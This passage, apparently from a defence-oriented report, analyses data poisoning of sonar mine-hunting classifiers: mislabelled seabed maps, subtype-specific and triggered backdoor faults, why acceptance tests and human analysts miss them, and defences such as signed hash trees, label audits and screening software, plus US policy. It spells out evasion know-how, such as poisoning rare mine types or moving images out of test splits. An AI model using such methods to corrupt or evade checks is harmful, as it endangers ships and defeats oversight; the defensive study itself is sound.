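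Planners can use the map to choose a shipping route. In *Multi-phase performance evaluation for modern minehunting systems*, Midtgaard, Warakagoda and colleagues calculate the risk that a ship following a given route will hit a mine. In the invented example, a mine on ground falsely labelled flat appears to have a 5% chance of having escaped detection, when the true chance is 40%. A mine on correctly labelled complex ground has a 16% chance. A planner choosing between the two using the map would send ships over the mislabelled ground.

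An enemy who knew which terrain the classifier would mislabel could place mines there. If all ten lay on the mislabelled ground, the search would miss four on average, compared with 1.6 if the map were correct. The enemy would have to both corrupt the classifier and predict where the navy would use it.

### When flat ground is labelled complex

The opposite error makes the search take longer but does not, on its own, reduce the number of mines found. In the table, labelling half the flat ground as complex makes the vehicle cover 21% more ground than it would with a correct map. The extra looks find a few more mines, so the search misses 0.80 mines instead of 0.94. Planners would think the search had gone worse than it had and might delay ships unnecessarily.

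A false seabed map can reduce detections if the vehicle runs short of time or battery power. Suppose the vehicle can search only 35% of the area a second time. With a correct map, it uses the second search only on complex ground and misses 1.06 mines on average. The false map marks 70% of the area for a second search. If the vehicle chooses half of that ground at random, it searches only half of the genuinely complex ground again and misses 1.35 mines on average.

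### Navigation and seabed records

Guerneve and colleagues suggest that terrain maps could also help vehicles plan safe routes around obstacles. A false map might then lead a vehicle towards rocks, but no published experiment has tested this. Aubard and colleagues note that researchers have paid less attention to the safety of underwater perception than to that of self-driving cars, even though an unreliable model could contribute to a collision or the loss of a vehicle. Many vehicles could still detect obstacles with a separate forward-looking sonar, which does not depend on the terrain map.

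Wrong labels could also outlast the mission if a navy saved them in its seabed records. The National Research Council described MEDAL as drawing on databases of sediment, roughness and clutter, and said operators could add information from charts and divers. A false bottom type in such a database could affect the plan for a later search, even after the navy had replaced the classifier that produced the error.

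## Failures at critical moments and why acceptance tests miss them

In an acceptance test, testers run a new classifier on images whose contents they know, and the navy accepts it if it scores well enough. This should catch poisoning that makes a model worse at everything, but it can easily miss a fault that affects few or none of the test images.

| Failure | What the operator sees | What it could cause | Test that would reveal it |
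|---|---|---|---|
| General loss of accuracy | More misses and false alarms on all kinds of object | Slow searches that leave more mines behind | An ordinary test on images with trustworthy labels |
| Silent loss of one class | Normal results, except that one kind of object never appears | A ship enters a "cleared" lane that still holds mines of that kind | A separate detection rate for each class and subtype |
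| Flood of false alarms | Far more contacts than usual | Analysts run out of time or start to ignore alerts | False alarm density over seabed that people have already inspected |
| Failure only with a trigger | Normal results until the trigger appears, then a confident wrong answer | An enemy hides chosen objects at a chosen time | A test that includes the trigger, which testers would have to know or guess |
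| Failure only in one place or condition | Normal results everywhere else | A minefield survives on one type of seabed or in one strait | A separate detection rate for each place and condition |

Operators would soon notice a general loss of accuracy or many false alarms, so these failures would mainly be useful to an attacker who wanted to cause delay. The other failures can be more dangerous because a missed mine looks the same as empty seabed on the operator's display.

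*Fragile Giants* (2024) uses the term *subpopulation attack* for poisoning meant to make a model fail on one natural group of inputs, such as a type of mine or seabed, without affecting its other predictions.

### Faults that wait for a crisis

Hershkovitz says a poisoned model can behave normally for months or years until a particular condition triggers the fault. His examples include a pattern on enemy vehicles, surroundings that appear in sensor data only when forces mobilise, and radio interference that occurs only in a conflict. The model passes acceptance tests if the peacetime test data contain none of these conditions.

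A fault that needs no trigger can also stay hidden. If an attacker mislabelled images of a mine that only one country uses, the classifier would fail only where that country had laid it. In the contractor's example that Stone reported, underwater vehicles move from the Baltic to the Strait of Hormuz. A fault affecting only Iranian mines would do no harm in the Baltic, so nobody there would notice it.

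More testing helps only if the test data contain the dangerous condition. If it occurs in a share q of images, the probability that n test images include it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the probability q that a test image triggers the fault is one in 10,000, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 21,188 images in the NATO sonar test set will trigger it. Even then, the testers would probably see only a few failures, which they could mistake for some of the 64 or so targets that a classifier with 90% detection would miss anyway. If q is zero, no number of tests will reveal the fault.

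Hershkovitz's account is a strategic argument and does not describe a known case. Waiting is risky for the attacker, who has to predict the conditions of a future conflict and hope that the developer does not replace the model first. But if the corrupted examples stay in the archive, any new model trained on them can learn the same fault.

### How little a lost class lowers accuracy

Overall accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on each class, weighted by the class's share of the test images. Let βᵢ be the share of class i and aᵢ the fraction of it that the classifier gets right. Then

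overall accuracy = β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + …

If poisoning reduces accuracy on one class from a₁ to zero and leaves the other classes alone, overall accuracy falls by β₁a₁, where β₁ is that class's share of the test set. Since a₁ cannot exceed 1, the fall cannot exceed β₁. Targets make up 639 of the 21,188 images in the NATO test set, so missing all of them lowers overall accuracy by at most 3.0 percentage points. If the classifier had previously found 90% of them, the fall would be 2.7 points.

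Dahme derives the same bound in the study of traffic sounds and concludes that overall accuracy cannot reveal the loss of a rare class. The proof limits how far accuracy can fall, but it does not show that testers would be unable to detect the fall. On a test as large as NATO's, chance would typically shift an accuracy of about 95% by only 0.15 points. A fall of 2.7 points would therefore stand out if testers had a clean model for comparison and nothing else had changed. Dahme says such a fall is smaller than the variation between training runs, but does not report that variation for the clean network.

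A stronger objection to accuracy is that fewer false alarms can offset missed targets. A classifier that finds 90% of the NATO targets and wrongly flags 5% of the background is 94.9% accurate, lower than the 97% it would score by labelling every image "background".

### When the detection rate hides a lost subtype

The detection rate, which counts only real targets, would immediately expose a model that finds nothing. It is less reliable at exposing the loss of one type of mine. For a classifier that finds 90% of targets, the standard error of the rate measured on 639 targets is

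√(0.9 × 0.1 / 639) = 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points. The measured rate would usually fall between 87.6% and 92.4%.

Suppose one subtype makes up 2% of the targets, or about 13 of them, and a poisoned model misses them all. Its true detection rate is 88.2%, down from 90%. If the navy rejected any model that scored below 87.6%, this one would still pass about two times in three.

Testers are more likely to detect poisoning if they run an older model on the same images and list the targets that only the older model found. A dozen mines of the same type on that list would stand out. This works only if the older model does not have the same fault and the testers know the type of each mine.

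### What testing by subtype requires

Once testers examine a subtype separately, they need few examples to notice its complete loss. A model that finds 90% of a subtype would miss all five examples in a five-example test only once in 100,000 tests. A partial loss is harder to measure. At a detection rate of 90%, testers need 100 examples of the subtype to reduce the standard error to 3 percentage points.

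The number of test targets needed grows quickly because a mine may be easy to find on one seabed and hard to find on another. Six types of mine on four types of seabed make 24 combinations. Five examples of each combination would require 120 targets, and 100 examples of each would require 2,400, nearly four times as many as in the NATO test set.

Suppose the testers use only five examples of each combination and investigate any combination in which the model misses at least four. If detection has fallen to 10% in one combination, they will notice 92% of the time. If it has fallen to 60%, they will notice only 9% of the time. A small test by subtype will therefore usually reveal that the model has almost stopped detecting a mine, but it will usually miss a more moderate drop in detection.

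Real sonar images may not exist for every combination of target and seabed. Gerg and Cowen built their synthetic images partly to supply combinations absent from the training data. Tests on such images cannot reveal a fault that depends on a detail the synthetic targets lack.

An attacker may also target a group that draws examples from several of the testers' categories. *Fragile Giants* describes finding groups by clustering examples according to a model's internal representations. Testers could use the same method to look for clusters with unusually high error rates. Testing one group and assuming the rest are similar would be risky, because some groups are much easier to poison than others.

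### Tests drawn from the corrupted archive

All of these tests depend on correct labels. Suppose an archive contains 100 images of cylindrical mines, an attacker relabels 60 of them as background, and the developer splits the archive at random into training and test halves. The test half will contain about 50 of the mine images, with about 30 labelled "background" and 20 labelled "target".

Scored against these labels, a poisoned model that calls every cylinder background gets 30 of the 50 right. A perfect model calls them all targets and gets only 20 right, because the other 30 count as false alarms. If the attacker had relabelled all 100 cylinders, the poisoned model would get a perfect score on them. Testers would also have no cylinders to examine separately, because the records would list none among the test targets.

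A random split can hide a backdoor in the same way. Some of the images with the trigger and a false label end up in the test half, where the model's wrong answers match the false labels and count as correct.

An insider who could edit the files that divide data into training, validation and test sets could move images out of the test set if they would reveal the poisoning, and so might not need to change any test labels. Dahme rates these files as highly exposed to label flipping and moderately exposed to backdoors.

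Splitting the data by date, as Gerg and Cowen did, would expose poisoning confined to the earlier years, but not labels that an insider had corrupted across all years. A more independent test would use objects that testers laid themselves or divers identified, with records outside the control of anyone who could alter the training archive.

### Second looks and shared models

If a classifier has a 90% chance of finding each mine on a single look and its errors are independent between looks, two looks find 99% of the mines (1 − 0.1 × 0.1). But a classifier that has learned to treat cylinders as background will probably make the same mistake on the second look, even if the vehicle approaches from a different direction.

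The size of this effect depends on how much the chance of detection varies between mines. Let p be the probability that one look finds a particular mine, p̄ its average over all the mines and Var(p) its variance. If chance alone decides whether each look succeeds for a given mine, two looks find on average a share of

1 − (1 − p̄)² − Var(p)

Two looks find 99% of the mines if every mine has a 90% chance of detection on each look, so that the variance in detection probability between mines is zero. If the model always finds nine-tenths of the mines and never finds the rest, the variance is 0.09 and two looks find 90%, the same as one look. A model that never found one subtype, making up 2% of the mines, but found the others 91.8% of the time would also average 90% on one look. Two looks would find 97.3% of the mines, and no number of looks would find more than 98%.

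A person can provide a more independent second check. *Underwater threat recognition* (2019) tested several ways of combining human operators with algorithms, using synthetic aperture and side-scan sonar images from mine countermeasures exercises off Belgium. The results supported keeping the operator integral to the process and using algorithms to extend and complement human work. A second classifier might also help, but if it was trained on the same false labels, it could have the same fault despite a different design.

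Sharing one model across a fleet removes another kind of backup. Suppose each of ten vehicles has a 1% chance of carrying a fault that hides a certain mine. The average number of faulty vehicles is 0.1 whether or not they share a model, but the chance that all ten fail together rises from one in 10²⁰ with independently developed models to one in 100 with a shared one. If the shared model has the fault, sending another vehicle to search the same area does not help.

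A fault in a shared model matters more as fleets grow. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy orders more underwater drones as Iran attacks on Hormuz intensify*, the Navy is buying more Lionfish drones, citing a growing need for mine detection and undersea reconnaissance. Sharing a model does help the defender in one way, because evidence from any vehicle can reveal a fault that affects them all. But someone first has to learn that the model missed a mine, perhaps because a diver or a different sensor found it.

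### How people respond to a confident error

Analysts can catch a model's misses only if they search all the imagery, not just the contacts it flags.

In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested 36 active-duty military personnel trained in the task. These analysts searched all the imagery, scrolling through sonar images of the seabed from practice missions, with artificial targets added. In some sessions, an automatic system circled suspected targets, with error rates like those of systems in service.

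The cues made no measurable difference to detection. When rested, participants found 79.4% of the main targets with cues and 78.7% without. They accepted about 27% of the wrong cues and rejected about 22% of the right ones, so they neither followed the system blindly nor ignored it. After about 24 hours awake, they found just as many targets, but their confidence became a less reliable sign that they were right. That could cause problems on a real mission, where analysts' confidence ratings influence which vehicles or divers go to investigate.

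The cueing system behaved the same way throughout, so the experiment does not show how people react when a trusted system fails. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues examined this with recorded heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). They told 48 physicians and final-year medical students that an AI system had been 96% accurate in validation. The system's recommendations were then right 90% of the time in the first block of recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the last.

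Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer. Those initial judgements did not get worse, so these participants were abandoning correct answers. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 reported afterwards, without being asked specifically, that the system had become less reliable. Users of a poisoned model that failed on one rare type of mine would have far fewer clues.

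Military crews have made similar mistakes with radar. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) describes two incidents in which operators of the US Patriot air-defence system had the final say over whether to fire but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army researchers called this "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". The radar errors were accidental, but a crew would have no more reason to question a deliberate one.

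The size of the effect varies widely. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from a simulated AI system. When the system's suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust in the system, as months of good performance might do for a model with a dormant fault. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* found a much smaller effect in radiography, where wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

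Asking people to search before they see the model's suggestions may help, although the evidence conflicts. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who gave their own answer first did no better overall and did worse in the last block. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people without medical training missed fewer cancers in mammograms when they searched each image before the computer's marks appeared. The results may differ because the marks draw attention away from the rest of the image, a problem that does not arise when someone classifies a sound. Mine hunting is more like the mammogram task, so Kunar's result is probably the better guide.

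People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without misleading cues. Kunar cites an earlier experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Smith and colleagues note that real mine analysts sometimes inspect entire datasets without finding a threat. Navies should therefore not assume that an analyst's unaided search will compensate for a model that no longer detects one type of mine.

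Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore alerts, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect, or to report more mines themselves. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, found the second effect when 70 novices looked for simulated mines in sonar images. The recognition software raised false alarms on 12% of the mine-free images in one session and 24% in another, with the same overall accuracy in both. Participants who did not know about the change reported mines more readily in the session with more false alarms, while those who knew applied much the same standard in both.

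The cry-wolf effect could be stronger at sea. Half of the images in the experiment contained mines, so 79% of the alerts were correct even at the higher false alarm rate. For a classifier that found 90% of the NATO targets and flagged 5% of the background, only 36% of alerts would be correct. Knocton and colleagues cite research showing that people follow alerts less often as the share of correct alerts falls.

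### Poisoning or an ordinary change in conditions

When a model begins to miss mines, poisoning is only one possible cause. The vehicle may have moved to a rougher seabed, someone may have changed the sonar's settings, or the enemy may have laid a new type of mine. Analysts may also have mislabelled some of the training data by accident. Hershkovitz warns that a poisoned model's failures would look like unexpected errors or ordinary drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data. The attacker could then plausibly deny responsibility.

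Testers can narrow down the cause by running an older model on the same new images. If both models fail, a change in conditions is the more likely cause, unless both were trained on the same corrupted data. If only the newer model fails, the testers should examine its latest training data. They can also run the newer model on images from familiar conditions. Drift should not affect its performance there, but a model poisoned to miss cylinders should still miss them. This second check would not reveal a fault that requires a trigger or a particular place.

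Even a suspicious pattern may have an innocent cause. Suppose that poisoning accounts for one in 100 unexplained falls in performance, and that a fall confined to one type of mine is ten times as likely under poisoning as under the other causes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of poisoning after such a fall is

(0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.09

An innocent cause is still about ten times as likely. These figures are invented, and there is no good basis for replacing the one in 100 with a real estimate because no cases of military data poisoning have been publicly confirmed.

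Field results are also ambiguous because the enemy can change what there is to find. If surveys find half as many mines this week as last week, the model may be failing or the enemy may have laid fewer.

A commander can stop using a suspect model and search the area again by other means before anyone knows the cause, but the developer needs to know it before repairing the model. Images from the new conditions may correct drift, but if the archive still contains poisoned examples, retraining on it could reproduce the fault.

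## Protecting and screening the data before training

Defenders have good reason to start with the archive, because a model retrained on poisoned data can learn the same fault again. Cryptographic records can show whether anyone has changed an image or label since a known date, but not whether the label was correct on that date. People have to check that, sometimes with the help of divers, though software can help them decide where to look.

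### Hashes, signatures and hash trees

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common standard, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single pixel in an image file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

A developer could calculate one hash for a whole archive, but a mismatch would reveal only that something had changed somewhere. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, also helps to locate the change. In the design that Dahme proposes, software builds the tree in three steps:

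1. For each example, it hashes the identifier, the label, and the fingerprints of the raw recording and the processed file together.
2. It joins these hashes in pairs and hashes each pair.
3. It repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains.

The table shows a tree for four images. It uses a toy hash that multiplies the first number by 37 and the second by 59, adds the results and keeps the last three digits, so a reader can check it by hand. Each image has a three-digit fingerprint and a label, which is 1 for "target" or 0 for "background". An attacker changes the label of image 3 from "target" to "background".

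| Item | Hash before the change | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 (fingerprint 412, target) | 303 | 303 |
| Image 2 (fingerprint 907, background) | 559 | 559 |
| Image 3 (fingerprint 268, target changed to background) | 975 | 916 |
| Image 4 (fingerprint 551, background) | 387 | 387 |
| Images 1 and 2 combined | 192 | 192 |
| Images 3 and 4 combined | 908 | 725 |
| Root | 676 | 879 |

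The false label changes the root from 676 to 879. A developer who has kept the original tree can find the change by working down from the root. The hash for images 1 and 2 still matches, so the change must be in the other pair, where only image 3 differs. For the 27,748 images in NATO's training and validation set, finding one changed label would take about 15 steps. The toy hash has only 1,000 possible values, so an attacker could easily find a different set of images with the same root, which is not feasible with SHA-256.

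An attacker who can replace both the data and the stored root could still hide the change. To prevent this, the data's owner signs the root, using software that combines it with a private key, a secret number that only the owner holds, to produce a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but cannot use that key to create a valid one for a different root. Before training, the developer's software recalculates the root from the files, compares it with the signed root and stops if they differ.

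The US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends a similar system in *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The owner signs the original data, and anyone who later revises the data signs the revision. The data are stored in a signed database that accepts only additions, apart from the occasional removal of outdated material. A permanently cropped or resized image becomes a new entry with a note of the change. Together, the entries form the data's provenance, a record of where the data came from and who changed them. If the database fails its check at the start of a training run, the NSA advises developers to abort the run and audit the whole database.

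A developer can also sign the files that divide the data into training, validation and test sets. An insider who later moved awkward images out of the test set would invalidate the signature.

Dahme and the NSA recommend signature methods that can withstand quantum computers. Navies may keep sonar archives for decades, and Dahme warns that an attacker could save today's signed records and forge altered versions once a quantum computer can break the older methods.

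### What a signature cannot show

A signature shows that data have not changed since someone signed them, but does not show that they were accurate at the time. If a dishonest analyst labels a mine "background" and the archive's owner then signs the data, the hash tree protects the false label along with all the others. The same applies to a decoy that analysts mistook for a mine, or an old error in an ally's data. The NSA similarly warns that content credentials, which are signed information about a file's origin and edits, cannot by themselves establish that the content is true.

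Cryptographic protections detect edits made after the data is signed, but not false labels supplied before signing. Dahme's own list of possible attackers includes a compromised labelling company and a malicious insider, either of whom could supply such labels. Dahme therefore goes too far in concluding that cryptographic protections are the only reliable defences against both label flipping and backdoors.

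Signing data early leaves attackers fewer opportunities to tamper with it. If an underwater vehicle signs each recording as it makes it, an attacker can't later alter the stored recording undetected without also stealing the vehicle's key, which leaves the labels as the main weak point.

### Checking whether labels are true

One check is to have two teams label the same images without seeing each other's answers. Raw agreement between them is a poor score because mines are rare. If each team marked 50 of 1,000 contacts as targets at random, they would still agree on about 90.5% of the contacts, nearly always because both had answered "background". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

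κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the teams agree that 40 contacts are targets and 940 are background, and each team marks 10 targets that the other does not. They agree on 98% of the contacts, so κ is (0.98 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.79. Now suppose a dishonest member of one team relabels 10 of the 40 agreed targets, all cylinders, as background. Agreement falls only to 97%, but κ falls to 0.65.

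A batch of images from a rougher seabed could lower κ by the same amount. The list of disagreements is more useful than κ because it would show ten new disputes over cylinders, and that the same team had labelled the object "background" every time.

Two teams who see only the sonar image may both mistake a boulder for a mine. Divers or an underwater camera can provide independent evidence, although a camera needs reasonably clear water. These inspections are expensive, so a navy can usually check only a sample, preferably soon after the survey.

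### How large an audit must be

The formula for the chance that a test includes a rare condition also applies to audits. If a share q of the labels is false, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one false label in a random sample needs to check n labels, where

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

which is roughly 3/q when q is small.

| Share of labels that are false | Labels to check for a 95% chance | Labels to check for a 99% chance |
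|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If 5% of the labels in a training set are false, an auditor needs to check 59 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false label. If only 0.1% are false, the number rises to 2,995. A navy might be able to send divers to 59 contacts, but hardly to 2,995. Relabelling a tenth of the mines in the NATO training set would make about 0.5% of its labels false, so an auditor would need to check about 600 for the same chance of finding one.

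These figures assume that the auditor recognises every false label. An auditor who has only the sonar image and recognises 80% of the false labels would need to check 748 labels instead of 598.

Honest mistakes make the task much harder. Suppose analysts normally get 2% of labels wrong, and an attacker raises this to 2.5%. Finding even ten false labels would then prove little. An auditor of a large archive would have to check about 7,400 labels to have a 90% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of suspecting an attack when there is none.

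A targeted sample can be far smaller than a random one. Suppose an attacker has relabelled 60 cylinders in the NATO training set as background. A random audit would need 692 images for a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor could instead use an older model to list the 500 "background" images that look most like targets. If 40 of the 60 cylinders were on that list, 36 images drawn from it at random would give the same chance. This method fails if the older model learned from the same false labels, so a careful auditor would combine a targeted sample with a random one. The auditor should also choose the images only after the labellers have signed their work, so that nobody can correct the chosen labels in advance.

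The navy can test labellers directly by planting images with known answers, preferably confirmed by divers, in their ordinary work. Suppose a dishonest labeller marks 60% of cylinders as background, while an honest one misses 10%. With five planted cylinders, the dishonest labeller would get at least three wrong 68% of the time, and the honest one less than 1% of the time. Planted mines of other types would not expose this labeller, who labels them honestly. The planted images must also look like ordinary work. A labeller who recognised a simulated mine, or remembered an image from an earlier test, could label it correctly and keep mislabelling others.

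### Screening by software

Since people cannot recheck every image, developers use software to choose which ones to examine first. The NSA recommends anomaly detection before training, but describes filtering as a best-effort task and says it cannot yet prescribe precise methods. Each of the three main approaches depends on an assumption about clean data.

| The software looks for | Assumption about clean data | What it can miss |
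|---|---|---|
| Unusual images | The developer has some trusted images, or knows how clean images differ from altered ones | False labels on ordinary images |
| Unusual internal activations | Most images with a given label are clean and look alike to the network | Poisoned images too few to form a visible group |
| Likely label errors | Most images of each kind have correct labels | False labels concentrated on one kind of object |

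As part of their work on patches, Liezenga and colleagues reviewed methods for finding unusual images. Some methods look for areas of an image with unusually dense, irregular detail, and need clean images to set the cutoff. Others are trained on known patches and are less reliable on new ones. A method called PAD needs no clean images because it looks for areas whose content and texture do not fit their surroundings.

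The researchers also tried four methods that factory inspection software uses to find product defects. These methods assume that normal images are all very similar. Three of the four did no better than chance at finding patches in COCO's varied photographs.

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes an image. To screen by activations, the developer trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training image through it and records the numbers from one of its last layers. Images of mines with a trigger and a false "background" label may form a separate group, because the network classified them by the trigger rather than the look of the seabed. The developer does not need a trusted set of images. But 100 such images would make up only 0.8% of those labelled "background" in the NATO training set, so a program that divided the "background" images into two groups would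 be more likely to separate ripples from flat sand than poisoned images from clean ones.

Software can find likely label errors by training a network on part of the data and using it to score the rest. If an image labelled "background" scores 0.9 for "target", someone should look at it. This works well when the false labels are few and scattered. But if an attacker has relabelled 60 of 100 cylinders as background, the network learns to classify cylinders as background. The labels that conflict with its predictions are then the 40 correct ones, and automatically changing every conflicting label would make those wrong too.

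People should review flagged images before anyone deletes or relabels them. Liezenga and colleagues write that a defender may want to keep poisoned images as evidence of what an opponent is trying to do.

### How AutoDetect finds a patch

TNO designed its screening tool, AutoDetect, for optical images. The tool uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder was trained on photographs from the COCO dataset, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes fairly well but rebuilds odd, high-contrast patches badly.

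The software measures the difference between the original and rebuilt images at each pixel. It averages these errors inside a 25-by-25-pixel window, which it slides across the 320-by-320-pixel image one pixel at a time. The image's score is the highest of these averages. The software also fits a normal distribution to the window errors from a set of clean images. It flags a new image if the score exceeds a percentile of that distribution chosen by the user, and Liezenga and colleagues suggest the 95th or higher. The percentile is based on individual windows, and each image contains 87,616 of them, so choosing the 95th does not mean that the software will flag 5% of clean images.

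On the military vehicle images, AutoDetect had an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.902 for PAD, the next-best method on those images. Its lead was larger on general photographs, with 0.965 against 0.633 on COCO and 0.970 against 0.725 on VOC2007.

AutoDetect needs a small set of clean images from the same domain as the suspect data. The researchers used 99 images for the military test, few enough to check by hand. This check is necessary because if 1% of a dataset were poisoned, 99 images chosen at random would have a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned image.

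The tool's main limitation is that it finds only visible, fairly large patches. On COCO, its AUROC was 0.965 for a patch 25 pixels wide, 0.802 for 20 pixels and 0.527, barely better than chance, for 15 pixels. The 15-pixel patch fills only 36% of the window, so averaging over the window dilutes its error. Using a 15-pixel window raised the AUROC for that patch to 0.831. No window size worked well on a 10-pixel patch, where the best AUROC was 0.632. Liezenga and colleagues question whether such small patches could poison a model, but a 10-pixel patch gave the highest attack success rate in their test of YOLOv10 at 30% poisoning.

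Patches with less contrast were also harder to find. The researchers do not expect AutoDetect to work against poisoning without patches, and it cannot detect label flipping. They did not test physical patches. They also did not retrain a detector after removing the flagged images, so their results do not show how much damage the screening would prevent.

Sonar would be a harder test. An autoencoder trained on photographs would probably rebuild sonar speckle badly across the whole image. Even with an autoencoder trained on sonar, the window rebuilt worst might be the one containing a mine's bright highlight, since mines are rare in the data. The software would then flag many of the images that a developer most needs to keep.

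### Why most flags may be false

In TNO's screening test, every image appeared once with a patch and once without, so half of the test set was poisoned. In a real archive, poisoned images would probably be much rarer, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flagged images.

Suppose a developer screens 10,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, with software that catches 85% of the poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. These rates are illustrative, though compatible with an AUROC of 0.941. The software flags 85 poisoned images and 495 clean ones, so only about 15% of the 580 flagged images are poisoned. In a test set where half the images are poisoned, 94% of the flagged images would be poisoned at the same rates.

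The screening still saves work because reviewers examine 580 images instead of 10,000. If they recognise all 85 poisoned images, the poisoning rate falls from 1% to 0.15%. The 15 that remain might be too few to plant a general backdoor but could still matter if they all showed one rare type of mine.

### Detecting manipulated satellite images

An attacker may add artificial or edited images to an open dataset, and researchers have built detectors for such images. The detectors' results all come from optical images and depend heavily on whether the detector was trained on the same kind of manipulation.

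*Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* (Zaveri and Maiya, 2026) compared 20 types of vision model at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation. The models had to distinguish authentic satellite images from three kinds of manipulation: AI-generated content, subtle changes to pixels, and visible patches. They generally recognised generated content and patches when the test images resembled the training images. They most often confused authentic images with those that had subtle pixel changes, the kind an attacker might use for clean-label poisoning. They also generalised poorly to unseen versions of the manipulations and to images from other datasets.

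Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured a similar problem in *GDD*. They assembled 18,410 real, generated and edited satellite and aerial images. They trained five detectors to tell real images from wholly generated ones, then tested them on images from familiar and unfamiliar generators. In the hardest test, the real images also came from unfamiliar datasets. The table shows the detectors' accuracy. Random guessing would score about 50%.

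| Detector | Familiar generators and real images | New generators | New generators and new real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% |

In the hardest test, Co-Spy wrongly classified 46% of the real images as fake. A military that started using a new satellite could see a detector reject much of its genuine imagery. AIDE did better, finding 79% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 18% of the real images. But if 100 of 10,000 images were fake, only about 4% of the images it flagged would be fake.

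A larger training set did not solve the problem. When Arndt and colleagues trained AIDE on an earlier collection of a million images, it scored 98% on that collection and averaged 60% on three others. Locating edits within an image was also difficult. A model trained on another earlier collection scored 0.95 out of 1 on that collection's test images but 0.27 on the new ones.

Even a perfect detector of manipulated images would leave label flipping and staged scenes untouched, because the images in those attacks are authentic.

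### Official guidance and what is binding

The joint guidance of May 2025 is advisory. Defence suppliers, federal agencies and others "are encouraged" to review it, according to CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). The guidance recommends hashes, signatures and screening, and advises buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their systems are free from known compromised data. Such a certificate offers little protection against poisoning that the supplier has not noticed.

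The speed of a change in performance is only a rough guide to whether a classifier has been attacked. The NSA's guidance says that a slow change is more likely to be drift and an abrupt one is more likely to be an attack, but ordinary changes in conditions can also be abrupt, and a dormant backdoor may cause no change at all.

Further joint guidance covers the AI supply chain. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), from New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ), lists data and models among the components that can introduce risks. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, organisations should use the guidance to decide what to ask and require of vendors. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) leaves each organisation to choose its measures based on its own risk assessment. It links those risks to the US National Institute of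 Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, which gives developers and buyers a common vocabulary but imposes no requirements on them.

US defence law imposes AI security duties, mainly on the Pentagon. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence act that became law on December 18, 2025, gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to implement a department-wide AI security policy. The policy must cover supply-chain attacks and set standards for testing and auditing systems against corruption. Congress also required a report on the department's AI security by August 31, 2026.

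US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework that covers data poisoning in the supply chain and insider threats. The framework must apply to the data used to develop a system as well as to the finished model. The Secretary must then change the Pentagon's procurement rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow it, weighing the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development. The law required a progress update to Congress within 180 days but set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules.

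Section 1513 already binds the Secretary, but contractors will have to follow the framework only once the Pentagon puts it into rules or contracts. *AI Framework for CMMC*, a guide for contractors by the consultancy Elevate, describes the framework as still in development after the progress update was due. A search in December 2026 found no official statement that the Pentagon had completed the framework, the department-wide policy or the report.

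Congress wants the Pentagon to build the framework on existing programmes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reports that the programme is under review and that the Pentagon has suspended its next phase, which was due on November 10, 2026. For now, the programme is allowed to require only self-assessments, according to the Pentagon's chief information officer. At the second of its two current levels, contractors assess themselves every three years against 110 security requirements and confirm each year that they still comply. Those requirements can make it harder for an intruder to reach a training archive, but none of them makes anyone check that the archive's labels are correct.

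## Defences during training, after training and on missions

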